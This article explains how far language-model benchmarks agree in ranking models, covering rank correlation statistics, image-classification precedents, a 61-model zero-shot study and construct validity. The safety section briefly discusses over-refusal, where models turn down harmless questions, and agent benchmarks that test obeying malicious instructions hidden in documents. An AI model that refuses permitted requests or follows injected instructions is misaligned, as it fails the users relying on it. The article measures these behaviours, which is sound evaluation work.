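# Do Benchmarks Rank Language Models the Same Way? Zero-Shot Evidence and What It Means for Choosing a Model

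## What it means for benchmarks to rank models alike

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Many companies and research groups publish language models, and most people use benchmarks to help them choose one. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Testers run every candidate model on the same items, score the answers, and rank the models from best to worst.

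Choosing a model is harder when two benchmarks rank the same models differently. Suppose a company wants a model to answer customers' questions about their insurance policies, and has five candidates. Model A comes first on a test of reading comprehension, model B comes first on a test of general knowledge, and neither test includes questions about insurance. The company has to guess which ranking better predicts how the models will do on its task, or whether either ranking predicts it at all. A developer who has several partly trained versions of a model and can afford to finish only one faces much the same problem.

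Rankings sometimes conflict because the benchmarks test different skills. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, November 2026) reports results on 206 professional tasks in eleven fields, from chip design to law. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, which requires different skills from most of the other fields. A buyer who wanted help with programming would therefore go wrong by looking only at the overall winner. *Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a case that is harder to explain, in which one benchmark of mathematical reasoning ranks model X above model Y and two others rank Y above X. All three supposedly test the same thing, so it is unclear which ranking a buyer should believe.

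A ranking also doesn't show whether the best model is good enough. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the top two models on Epoch's own capabilities index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

### How a model takes the test

In direct evaluation, testers run a model as its developer released it, without first training it on the task. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) describes this as the prevalent way to compare language models. The prompt is the text that testers give the model. A zero-shot prompt contains the question but no solved examples, while a few-shot prompt puts some solved examples before the question (five, if it is "five-shot"). The examples make the task clearer and show what form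 the answer should take, such as a single letter rather than a sentence.

Developers first train a base model, which learns only to predict text. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may continue with more questions, because text often contains lists of questions. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and answer in a chat, which produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind most people have used. They often publish both, and a ranking may list them as separate entries.

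Testing a model "as released" still leaves the tester some choices. Instruction-tuned models usually take input in a chat template, a set of fixed markers that separate the user's message from the reply. Zhang and colleagues tried each instruction-tuned model with and without the template, and kept whichever setting did better on separate validation items.

Scoring can work by comparing the probabilities of given answers. Take a school science item: "Which gas do plants take in to make sugar?", with the options oxygen, carbon dioxide, nitrogen and helium. The tester attaches each option to the question in turn and computes the probability that the model assigns to it. If the option consists of the tokens t₁, t₂ and so on (a token is a word or a piece of one), this is

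P(option | question) = p(t₁ | question) × p(t₂ | question, t₁) × …

The model earns the point if "carbon dioxide" scores highest, and it doesn't have to write anything. Longer options tend to get lower products because they have more factors, so some testers adjust for length, and that adjustment can change which option scores highest.

Alternatively, the tester can let the model write an answer and then check the text. A typical question is: "Pens come in packs of 12. Mia buys 3 packs and gives away 5 pens. How many does she have left?" A small program looks for the final number in the reply, and the model gets the point if that number is 31. A model can fail this test for reasons that have little to do with arithmetic. It may write "thirty-one", which the program does not recognise, or it may give the right answer and then start on a new problem, so that the program picks up the wrong number.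 Base models are especially prone to this because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, they usually keep producing text until they reach the length limit, which also makes this kind of test take a lot of computation.

Two tests with the same questions could rank models differently if one of them also rewards tidy answers, so the scoring rule is part of the benchmark.

### Measuring agreement

Ranking agreement is the degree to which two benchmarks put the same models in the same order. The most direct way to measure it is to go through the models two at a time. With n models there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Let P be the number of pairs that both benchmarks order alike, and Q the number that they order oppositely. The pairs in Q are flipped pairs. Kendall's τ (tau), which the statistician Maurice Kendall introduced in 1938, is

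τ = (P − Q) / (n(n − 1)/2)

It is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated.

Spearman's ρ (rho) uses positions instead of pairs. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient, computed on the models' ranks. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and no models tie, the formula simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

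Suppose benchmark 1 orders five models A B C D E, and benchmark 2 orders them B A C E D.

| Model | Rank on benchmark 1 | Rank on benchmark 2 | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Five models make ten pairs. Two pairs, A and B and D and E, switch order, and the other eight keep theirs, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The squared rank differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

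Without ties, every pair belongs to either P or Q, and τ is simply 1 minus twice the flipped share. Turned round,

flipped share = (1 − τ)/2

which gives (1 − 0.6)/2 = 0.2 here, the two pairs in ten. For someone choosing between two models this is probably the more useful number. It is the chance that a pair picked at random from the list changes order when the benchmark changes, and for unrelated rankings it would be about one half. It also makes verbal labels easier to judge. Qian and colleagues score a benchmark by its average τ with other benchmarks in the same domain, and call the result high above 0.7, moderate from 0.4 to 0.7 and low below that. By the formula, a benchmark can earn the label "high" with nearly 15 flipped pairs in a hundred, and "moderate" with 30.

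Neither coefficient gives extra weight to first place. If benchmark 2 had produced the order A C B E D, τ would still be 0.6 and ρ would still be 0.8, but both benchmarks would have ranked A first. The coefficients cannot distinguish these two cases, though the difference matters a great deal to a buyer who wants only the best model.

Both also depend on which models are on the list. Suppose we add five much weaker models to the original example, and both benchmarks place them at the bottom in the same order. There are then 45 pairs, still with two flips, and τ rises from 0.6 to 0.91, although the benchmarks disagree about A and B as much as before. So τ can be high across models of very different ability even when the benchmarks disagree considerably about the few that a buyer is seriously considering.

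### Why τ and ρ do not compare

Published studies use both coefficients, but a τ from one study can't be compared directly with a ρ from another because they are on different scales. On the same data ρ is usually larger, as it was above, and no fixed formula converts one to the other. For example, if benchmark 2 had ordered the five models C A B D E, two pairs would flip (C with A, C with B) and τ would again be 0.6. But ρ would fall to 0.7, because C would have moved two places and ρ squares the rank differences, which gives larger moves more weight.

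The same thing happens in real data. *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) ranks 16 vision-language models, which match pictures with text, on three related measures. For the three pairings of these measures, τ is 0.48, 0.67 and 0.35, and ρ is 0.65, 0.88 and 0.41. A reader who saw 0.65 in one article and 0.48 in another might well conclude that the first had found better agreement, even though both numbers describe the same pair of rankings. The paper also reports that 31, 20 and 39 of the 120 model pairs flip order, as (1 − τ)/2 predicts.

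When scores follow a joint normal distribution (a bell curve in two dimensions), a τ of 0.5 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.69 in a large sample. This conversion is only a rough guide, since for the τ of 0.35 above it gives a ρ of about 0.50, and the actual ρ was 0.41.

### Ties and near-ties

When models tie, some pairs are neither alike nor flipped, and plain τ can no longer reach 1 even for two identical rankings. The usual remedy is τ-b, which the programming library SciPy computes by default:

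τ-b = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + T)(P + Q + U))

T is the number of pairs that tie only on benchmark 1, and U is the number that tie only on benchmark 2. Pairs that tie on both are not counted. With no ties, τ-b equals τ. Suppose that D and E in the original example had tied on benchmark 2. Then P = 8, Q = 1, T = 0 and U = 1, so τ-b = 7/√90, or about 0.74. The formula for the flipped share is now only approximate. It gives 13%, while the true share is 10%, or one pair in ten.

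Exact ties matter less in practice than near-ties. A benchmark has a limited number of items, so a model that leads by half a point might well have trailed on a different sample of similar questions. To allow for this, Zhang and colleagues repeat their analysis, counting two models as tied on a benchmark unless the difference between their scores is statistically significant at the 95% level. They then compute τ-b.

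The allowance can make a large difference to how serious a set of flips looks. The three comparisons in *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* contain 90 flips, all of which a raw τ counts equally. Only seven meet the paper's stricter test, which requires the gap between the two models to be clearly different from zero on both measures. In the other 83 cases, the models may still differ in quality, but the data are too thin to say that the two measures really disagree about them.

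### The ImageNet precedent

Researchers had good reason to expect benchmarks to agree on how language models rank, because they had already seen such agreement in image classification. For most of the 2010s, work in that field centred on a 1,000-class version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Critics worried that a decade of tuning had produced models that were good at ImageNet and little else.

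Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by making the test again. They went back to the photo-sharing site Flickr, collected images from about the same period, hired crowd workers to check them under the original instructions, and assembled a new test set of 10,000 pictures. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14%. The order of the models hardly moved. A straight line summarised the relation between the two tests well:

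new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Because the line slopes upward, a model that scored higher than another on the old test should also score higher on the new one, unless scatter around the line reverses their order. ResNet-152 ranked 21st on both tests, and AlexNet ranked 64th on both. The rankings agreed almost perfectly overall, but the top model changed. The model ranked first on the old test fell to third on the new one, and the fourth rose to first. Those two had been 0.4 points apart on the old test, and both scored 72.2% on the new one.

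That test changed little, since the new pictures came from the same source and showed the same classes of object. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a dataset of the same size as ImageNet, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 images each, but made it as different as they could in other ways. The classes were new and deliberately arbitrary, the images came from a general crawl of the web, and software chose them by their captions, with no person checking the labels. They then trained nine landmark model designs on it from scratch, with the same amount of tuning for each. The best accuracy was about 60%, compared with 85% on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in exactly the same order on both datasets. Their improvements over AlexNet also matched closely, with a correlation of 0.99.

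Nine designs that span a decade of progress are easier to rank than nine from the same year, so the perfect score makes the evidence look slightly stronger than it is. Salaudeen and Hardt also acknowledge a 2019 study by Simon Kornblith and colleagues in which rankings did not carry over cleanly to some smaller and older image datasets, although accuracies still correlated strongly. But the general pattern was solid. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a study of what benchmark scores can support, reviews evidence that model rankings also stay largely the same whether the scoring rule requires the right class on the first guess or accepts it among five guesses.

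The image classifiers that Recht and colleagues tested had all learned from ImageNet's training pictures, and Salaudeen and Hardt gave every design the same training data before each test. Language models under direct evaluation don't have the advantage of this common preparation. Their developers train them on different and often secret mixtures of text, so the models differ in task familiarity, meaning how well their earlier training prepared them for a test's task and format. When Zhang and colleagues compared zero-shot rankings of language models, the average τ between two benchmarks was 0.52, which means the benchmarks disagreed on the order of about 24 in every 100 pairs of models.

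## Zero-shot rankings of 61 models on 24 benchmarks

That average comes from the baseline of an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who tested whether benchmarks agree better when every model first gets the same training on a benchmark's task. For the baseline, they ran all 61 models as released, with zero-shot prompts, on each of the 24 benchmarks under the same conditions. They published τ for every pair of benchmarks, so anyone can check the average.

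### The models and the tests

The models belong to six families, each a series that one developer builds along similar lines. Qwen (Alibaba) is by far the largest, with 26 models. Llama (Meta), Gemma (Google) and Pythia (the non-profit research group EleutherAI) have eight each. Yi (the Chinese company 01.AI) has seven, and GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) has four. Of the 61 models, 37 are base models and 24 are instruction-tuned.

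The models differ widely in strength. The smallest Pythia has 70 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the largest Qwen models have about 14 billion. Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 took more than 5,000 times as much computation as training that Pythia. Having many pairs this unequal should raise τ, as the five weak models did in the earlier example.

All the tests came from one library, EleutherAI's *lm eval*, which offers over 60 standard academic benchmarks and hundreds of variants. Each test therefore used the same wording and scoring rule for every model, so none of the disagreement comes from laboratories running the same test differently.

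The experiment needed training data, so the researchers kept only benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples, which left 37. For 28 benchmarks, the library compares the probabilities of given answers, and for the other nine, the model writes its answer. The researchers dropped seven of the nine to save computation and because written answers are too hard for the smallest models. They dropped five more benchmarks because over a fifth of the models did not improve on them with training, and one, Paws-EN, because of its strange ranking. The remaining 24 fall into six categories.

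| Category | Benchmarks | What the items ask |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | MNLI, QNLI, RTE, CoLA, SST-2, MRPC, QQP, WiC, ANLI | Mostly judgements about sentences, such as whether one follows from another or whether two mean the same |
| Commonsense reasoning | Winogrande, CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag, Social-IQA | Which answer or continuation makes everyday sense |
| Question answering | OpenBookQA, NQ-Open, BoolQ, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge | School science, questions from web searches, yes-or-no questions about a passage |
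| Physics, biology and chemistry | SciQ, PIQA | Science exam questions, and which of two ways to do a practical task would work |
| Mathematics | MathQA, GSM8K | Word problems |
| Medicine | MedMCQA, HeadQA | Questions from medical and healthcare exams |

Some of these benchmarks are narrower than their names suggest. For instance, the task list in the study's code, socialfoundations' *LM-Harmony*, includes only the first round of ANLI. Zhang and colleagues also tested instruction-tuned models with and without the chat template and kept the better setting for each model. In the first version of the paper, from July 2025, they observed that leaving out the template often led to better scores, so some chat models probably earned their rank in a mode that few people use.

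### The size and spread of the disagreement

The average τ across the 276 pairs of benchmarks is 0.52, so about 440 of the 1,830 pairs of models change order, on average, when a buyer switches from one benchmark to another. Zhang (2026), the study's first author, calls this level of agreement "a modest correlation at best" in the blog post *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*.

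It is certainly more than luck. For two unrelated rankings of n models, τ scatters around zero with a standard deviation of

√( 2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)) )

which is about 0.09 for 61 models. An average of 0.52 is far outside that range, so the benchmarks clearly measure something in common.

The values vary very widely around the average, though. The flips in the table are rounded estimates from the formula (1 − τ)/2, and the last column gives τ-b with statistically insignificant differences counted as ties.

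| Pair of benchmarks | τ | Flipped pairs out of 1,830 | τ-b |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge | 0.86 | 130 | 0.90 |
| HellaSwag and PIQA | 0.84 | 150 | 0.86 |
| MNLI and RTE | 0.78 | 200 | 0.85 |
| MedMCQA and HeadQA | 0.62 | 350 | 0.69 |
| GSM8K and MathQA | 0.55 | 410 | 0.59 |
| NQ-Open and ARC-Challenge | 0.43 | 520 | 0.52 |
| MRPC and QQP | 0.38 | 570 | 0.41 |
| NQ-Open and WiC | −0.11 | 1,020 | −0.10 |

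ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge agree most closely, as expected, because they are the easier and harder parts of one collection of school science questions. Even so, about 130 model pairs change order between them. Only ten of the 276 benchmark pairs reach a τ of 0.80, and all ten are within a group of seven benchmarks: the two ARC tests, HellaSwag, PIQA, Winogrande, OpenBookQA and HeadQA. A buyer who looked only at these seven would conclude that benchmarks agree fairly well.

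NQ-Open is at the other extreme, with an average τ of 0.23 against the other 23 benchmarks. It uses questions that people typed into Google, and the model has to write a short answer rather than choose from options. The study's only three negative τ values are for NQ-Open paired with WiC, CoLA and QQP. None is much more than one standard deviation below zero, so NQ-Open's ranking of models is unrelated to theirs rather than reversed.

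Qwen1.5-14B, one of the largest models in the study, ranked about 50th of 61 on NQ-Open, alongside GPT-2 and Pythia models a small fraction of its size. It very likely knows more than they do, and it ranked 14th after some training on the task. Zhang suggests that a model does well on NQ-Open when its earlier training happened to include a lot of text in question-and-answer form, which would mean the test partly measures familiarity with the task. Strict scoring of written answers may also affect the rankings.

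Leaving out NQ-Open only raises the average agreement from 0.52 to 0.54, so the other benchmarks also disagree with one another. No benchmark can safely stand in for the rest. The five that agree best with the others (ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, MathQA, OpenBookQA and BoolQ) each average 0.61, which still means about 20 of every 100 pairs of models are ranked in the opposite order.

The language-understanding tests pull the average down much more. Averaging the published values by group shows how:

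- The 15 benchmarks outside language understanding agree with one another at 0.63.
- The nine language-understanding benchmarks agree with one another at 0.54.
- A language-understanding benchmark and one from outside agree at only 0.43.

Part of the reason may be that most of the nine tests have just two possible answers. A small model that can't make sense of the bare question may answer "yes" to everything, in which case its score is the share of items whose correct answer is "yes". That score depends little on how well the model understands language, so it is no reason to expect a similar rank on a science test.

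### Agreement within a category

Benchmarks in the same category don't agree on how to rank models much more than benchmarks in general do. Someone choosing a model for mathematics therefore can't avoid the disagreement just by ignoring irrelevant tests, such as grammar, and looking only at mathematics benchmarks.

| Category | Benchmark pairs inside it | Average τ inside | Average τ with other categories |
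|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | 36 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 6 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Question answering | 10 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Physics, biology and chemistry | 1 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Medicine | 1 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

The last column averages the published pair values. One sentence in the paper gives 0.52 for benchmarks within language understanding, but the 36 published values average 0.54. Over the whole study, two benchmarks from the same category agree only slightly more than two from different categories (0.57 against 0.50). Same-category benchmarks rank 21 in 100 pairs of models in opposite orders, compared with 25 in 100 for benchmarks from different categories.

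Sharing a subject doesn't make the two mathematics benchmarks agree especially well. MathQA and GSM8K both consist of word problems, and their τ is 0.55, but 15 of the other 22 benchmarks agree with MathQA better than GSM8K does. HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene, agrees with MathQA at 0.76. This is probably because MathQA and HellaSwag are both multiple choice, while GSM8K requires the model to work out the problem in writing. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), a follow-up, finds that the two mathematics rankings agree substantially better once each model has had some practice on the test.

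The medical exams show a similar pattern. HeadQA agrees with MedMCQA, the other medical exam, at 0.62, but with both ARC school science tests at 0.83. MRPC and QQP, which both ask whether two pieces of text mean the same thing, agree at only 0.38.

Three of the six categories contain only two benchmarks each, so these examples need some care. The 0.55 for mathematics covers only MathQA and GSM8K, and other mathematics tests could well agree better or worse. The question-answering average depends heavily on NQ-Open. Without that test it rises from 0.61 to 0.75, so the other four benchmarks agree quite well. A category can therefore be reliable if its tests are alike in both form and subject, but a buyer can't tell from the category's label whether they are.

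### How much of it is chance

Some flips are bound to be noise. A score of 60% on a 500-item test has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so two models need to be roughly 6 points apart for the difference to be statistically significant. With 10,000 items, the most the study used, a gap of about 1.4 points is enough. Many of the 61 models are closer together than that on some tests.

Zhang and colleagues checked this in two ways. Counting insignificant differences as ties raised the average from 0.52 to 0.58. Keeping only the ten benchmarks with more than 2,000 test items gave an average of 0.51. If small tests were the main cause of the disagreement, these ten benchmarks should have agreed with each other clearly more.

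NQ-Open is one of the ten large tests in the second check, so it weighs more heavily in their average than in the full one. Removing it from both averages hardly changes the comparison, leaving 0.57 for the large tests and 0.54 for the full set. Chance seems to explain at most a small part of the disagreement.

The figure of 0.58 is harder to interpret than it looks, because τ-b falls below 1 even when no pair flips. Suppose that one benchmark clearly separates 90 of 100 model pairs, and that another clearly separates only 60 of those 90 and orders them all the same way. There isn't a single reversal, yet

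τ-b = 60 / √(90 × 60) ≈ 0.82

Some of the gap between 0.58 and 1 must come from pairs like the other 30, which one test can separate and the other can't. So the share of model pairs that two benchmarks clearly rank in opposite orders must be below 24%, though the paper doesn't report it. For a buyer, a clear reversal means the choice of benchmark matters, while a tie on one test only means the other test is more informative about that pair.

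### Models of similar strength

Buyers usually compare models that fit their budget or computer, so they rarely choose between a tiny model and a large one. To see how well benchmarks agree in that situation, the researchers grouped the models by size and calculated the average τ within each group of at least five. The model counts below are based on the sizes in the models' names.

| Parameters (billions) | Models | Average τ | Flipped pairs in 100 |
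|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 12 | 0.38 | 31 |
| 1 to 2 | 11 | 0.53 | 24 |
| 2 to 3 | 5 | 0.45 | 28 |
| 6 to 7 | 5 | 0.34 | 33 |
| 7 to 8 | 8 | 0.19 | 41 |
| 9 to 10 | 5 | 0.15 | 43 |

For models with 7 to 10 billion parameters, the ranking on one benchmark is close to useless for predicting the ranking on another. More than 40 in 100 pairs of models switch order between benchmarks, compared with the 50 expected if the rankings were unrelated. The better of two 7-billion-parameter models on one benchmark therefore has only about a 60% chance of being ahead on another.

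Zhang and colleagues expected benchmarks to agree less when ranking models of the same size. How good a model can become depends strongly on how much computation went into its training, and that amount tends to vary less among such models. When the real differences between models are smaller, incidental differences in format and preparation affect the ranking more.

This also helps explain why the models with 1 to 2 billion parameters do so much better. They are similar in size but differ in strength, since the group includes a GPT-2 model from 2019 as well as far more recent ones. Qwen1.5-1.8B took about 15 times as much computation to train as Pythia-1B, whereas among the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Gemma-7B took only about 1.7 times as much as Qwen1.5-7B. The group under 1 billion probably has a different problem. The researchers mention that some models with fewer than 500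 million parameters score near chance on certain tasks even after training, and when several models are guessing, their order is random.

The averages for individual size groups are imprecise. By the formula given earlier, τ for two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of 0.41 with five models and 0.29 with eight. Averaging over 276 benchmark pairs removes much of this noise, but all 276 values still come from the same few models. The group from 9 to 10 billion parameters has two Gemma 2 models and three Yi models, and replacing one of them might change the average substantially. The group from 7 to 8 billion has six Qwen models and two Gemma models, and four of the eight are instruction-tuned versions of the other four. The general pattern is therefore more reliable than the exact values of 0.15 and 0.19. Tie-adjusted values aren't available by size, so it isn't clear how many of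 these flips are near-ties.

Grouping by family gives another kind of similarity. GPT-2 is missing because it has only four models.

| Family | Models | Average τ | Flipped pairs in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 26 | 0.57 | 22 |
| Llama | 8 | 0.51 | 25 |
| Gemma | 8 | 0.43 | 29 |
| Pythia | 8 | 0.25 | 38 |
| Yi | 7 | 0.25 | 38 |

Benchmarks agree no better when ranking models from a single developer than when ranking all 61, except for Qwen models, where agreement is slightly higher. This suggests that differences between developers' mixtures of training text are not the main reason benchmarks disagree. The evidence is weak, though, because developers also change their training data from one generation to the next, and the Qwen models come from three generations.

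Pythia is a better test because its eight models all trained on about 300 billion tokens and differ mainly in size, with the largest having about 170 times as many parameters as the smallest. The benchmarks' rankings agree only weakly (τ = 0.25), even though every benchmark should order the models roughly by size. Different training data can hardly be the reason. More likely, these fairly weak base models can't infer the task from a bare question, so they all score near chance on many tests and their order means little. Agreement between the rankings rises to 0.88 after the models train on each task, which fits this explanation.

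Yi has the same τ, apparently for a different reason. All seven Yi models have 6 or 9 billion parameters, and the largest training run used less than twice as much computation as the smallest. The models seem too close in quality for benchmarks to agree on an order, and training them on the tasks barely increases the agreement. So a τ of 0.25 can mean that the models can't do the test, or that they do it about equally well. A buyer can often tell which by checking whether the scores are near what guessing would give.

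### What the sample leaves out

The choice of benchmarks affects the average, most visibly in the case of Paws-EN, which asks whether two similarly worded sentences have the same meaning. Under direct evaluation, its ranking had a negative τ with the rankings from 23 of the 24 other benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to the unusual prompt in the test library and excluded Paws-EN.

Including Paws-EN would have brought the average below 0.48. It would have raised the number of benchmark pairs from 276 to 300, and 23 of the 24 new values would have been negative. Leaving it out makes sense if the average is meant to describe the skills that benchmarks measure, because its prompt is faulty. But Paws-EN is a real example of what can go wrong for someone who takes a benchmark from a standard library and trusts the ranking, since they have no warning about the prompt.

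The sample also contains very few tests with written answers. Only GSM8K and NQ-Open remain of the original nine, and their rankings barely agree (0.06). Two tests are too few to tell whether written tests generally disagree or NQ-Open is unusual. This gap matters because most people use language models by having them write.

Results for single benchmarks are less stable than the average. The overall τ was 0.51 in the first version of the paper and almost the same in the final one, but the outlier changed. Zhang and colleagues first named MRPC, at 0.23. In the final version, MRPC is at 0.34 and NQ-Open is the outlier, at 0.23. Reading much into a difference of 0.1 between two benchmarks in this study would be unwise.

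Most of the 24 benchmarks also date from before 2022, because newer ones seldom come with training data. They don't include MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge that Zhang mentions as an example in the blog post. The models all came out before 2025 and have at most about 14 billion parameters, so they include none of the leading models of 2026.

Agreement could be better or worse for those leading models. They understand a question without examples far more reliably than a small Pythia does, so fewer of their scores should be near chance, which would improve agreement. But they are also close competitors, and the benchmarks in this study agreed least about close competitors.

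## Agreement among benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing

In the 61-model study, benchmarks in the same category agreed only slightly more than benchmarks in different categories, but the categories were loose. Other studies have used a method from psychology to look more closely at what benchmarks are supposed to measure.

Psychologists can't measure intelligence or anxiety as directly as height, so they judge a new test partly by comparing its results with those of other tests. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued that tests of the same concept should agree (convergent validity) and that tests of different concepts should agree less (discriminant validity).

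*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematics as an example. If MATH, FrontierMath and AIME 2024 all measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should correlate. But if those scores correlate just as strongly with scores on a history test, the label "mathematics" gives a buyer no reason to trust these tests over the history test when choosing a model for mathematics.

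Campbell and Fiske also warned that two tests can agree only because they share a method, such as multiple choice. They therefore recommended testing each concept with several methods.

### Sorting 56 benchmarks by concept

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 instruction-tuned models on 56 benchmarks and labelled each benchmark with a concept, based mainly on what its creators said it measured. Seventeen benchmarks fell under four capability concepts: reasoning, knowledge, reading comprehension and summarisation. The other 39 fell under seven safety concepts: refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour. A refusal benchmark checks whether a model turns down harmful requests, and an over-refusal benchmark checks whether it turns down harmless ones.

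The models came from 31 families and included closed models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the prompts were zero-shot, with a short instruction such as to reply only with a letter. The temperature was 1, so the models sampled each word from their predicted probabilities instead of always choosing the most likely one. Scores therefore vary a little from run to run, which may slightly lower agreement between benchmarks.

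The researchers dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one, and four more because of problems with answer format. They calculated Spearman's ρ between the rankings from each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, so these values aren't comparable with the τ values for the 61 models.

### Capability benchmarks

Capability benchmarks agree with one another fairly well, whether or not they claim to measure the same capability. Summarisation is the exception. When it is excluded, the average ρ between two benchmarks with the same capability label equals the average between two with different labels, to two decimal places. A reasoning benchmark predicts the ranking on a knowledge benchmark about as well as it predicts the ranking on another reasoning benchmark.

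Desai and colleagues checked this using the answers to individual questions. They assumed that each model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, so that

P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

For each pair of benchmarks, researchers hid a fifth of the results and predicted them in two ways, giving each model either one ability for both benchmarks or a separate ability for each. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher predicted probability of being correct than a random wrong one. If two benchmarks measure different things, separate abilities should predict much better. For a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, separate abilities raised AUC by only 0.011, less than the 0.016 gain for two reasoning benchmarks.

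The result was almost identical for the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released later. One possible explanation is a general factor, a single ability that influences most scores. The researchers did not remove its influence. The labels may also be too broad, since "reasoning" here includes school mathematics, law school admission questions and everyday common sense.

Qian and colleagues grouped mathematics benchmarks more narrowly. They tested 11 models on five benchmarks in each of three domains. In the table, consistency is a benchmark's average τ within its domain.

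| Domain | Lowest consistency | Highest consistency | Average | Flipped pairs in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.52 (AIME 2024) | 0.76 (OmniMath) | 0.69 | 16 |
| General reasoning | 0.71 (DROP) | 0.79 (ARC) | 0.75 | 13 |
| Knowledge and understanding | 0.65 (MMLU-Pro) | 0.79 (SuperGPQA) | 0.73 | 14 |

These values are well above the 0.57 for same-category benchmarks among the 61 models. The choice of models probably explains much of the difference, because the 11 models range from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, with large steps in size within each family. Agreement within a domain also doesn't prove that its benchmarks measure the same concept. For example, the "knowledge and understanding" domain includes IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, and EQ-Bench, which tests emotional intelligence, yet both have a consistency of 0.75.

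The consistency measure tests only whether benchmarks of the same ability agree (convergent validity), but the paper also gives each model's average score in each domain. These averages allow a rough check of whether benchmarks of different abilities agree less (discriminant validity). Ranking the 11 models by them gives a τ of 0.82 between general reasoning and knowledge, but only 0.49 between mathematics and general reasoning and 0.45 between mathematics and knowledge. Mathematics agrees less with the other domains than individual mathematics benchmarks agree with each other, even though averages over five benchmarks are less noisy than single benchmarks and should agree better.

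Llama 3.1 70B, for example, ranks second of the 11 models in general reasoning but seventh in mathematics. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, trained on a larger model's worked reasoning, ranks fifth in mathematics and ninth in both other domains. So a buyer can learn something from a mathematics ranking that the other rankings don't show, at least when some of the candidates were specially trained in step-by-step reasoning. Putting mathematics in a broad "reasoning" group, as Desai and colleagues did, could hide these differences.

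A benchmark can have a low consistency score and still be good. AIME 2024 has the lowest consistency of all 15, yet it comes first on the combined quality score that Qian and colleagues propose. It separates the models widely, and larger models rarely fail questions that smaller ones in the same family get right. It also has only 30 questions, so some of its disagreement with the other benchmarks must be noise. The researchers acknowledge that judging benchmarks by other benchmarks risks being circular. A test that was better than its peers could get a low consistency score just for being different.

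### Safety benchmarks

Benchmarks that share a safety label agree much less than benchmarks that share a capability label, with an average ρ that is 0.29 lower. For refusal, safety detection and bias, many pairs of benchmarks have correlations that are close to zero or negative. The gap between safety and capability is wider among newer models, at 0.38 for the newer half and 0.21 for the older half.

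Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks tend to rank models in opposite orders, with an average ρ of −0.42. Their designers would expect this, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on refusal and the worst possible score on over-refusal. A company that wants a customer service assistant could easily choose the wrong model by picking the top scorer on a refusal benchmark, because that model may also refuse harmless questions.

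Some safety rankings mostly reflect capability. WMDP, which Desai and colleagues label a test of unsafe behaviour, consists of multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Models with more scientific knowledge tend to answer more of these questions correctly, so they look less safe.

Weak agreement between two tests may mean that one or both are bad, or that the concept has many sides and each test covers a different one. Desai and colleagues decline to treat low correlations as evidence of poor construction. They compare benchmarks to the signs in the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. The score adds up five signs that don't have to correlate, and it would make no sense to discard one because it disagreed with the rest.

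*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) ranked 12 models on four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which act through tools such as email and web browsers. The rankings had a Kendall's W of 0.10. W measures agreement among several rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, and four unrelated rankings would average 0.25, so the benchmarks showed no sign of agreement. But they covered three different risks: carrying out harmful requests, obeying malicious instructions hidden in documents, and breaking rules to reach a target. There is no strong reason to expect a model that avoids one of these to avoid the others.

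Small samples can also create apparent patterns. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), two agent-safety measures had a rank correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models.

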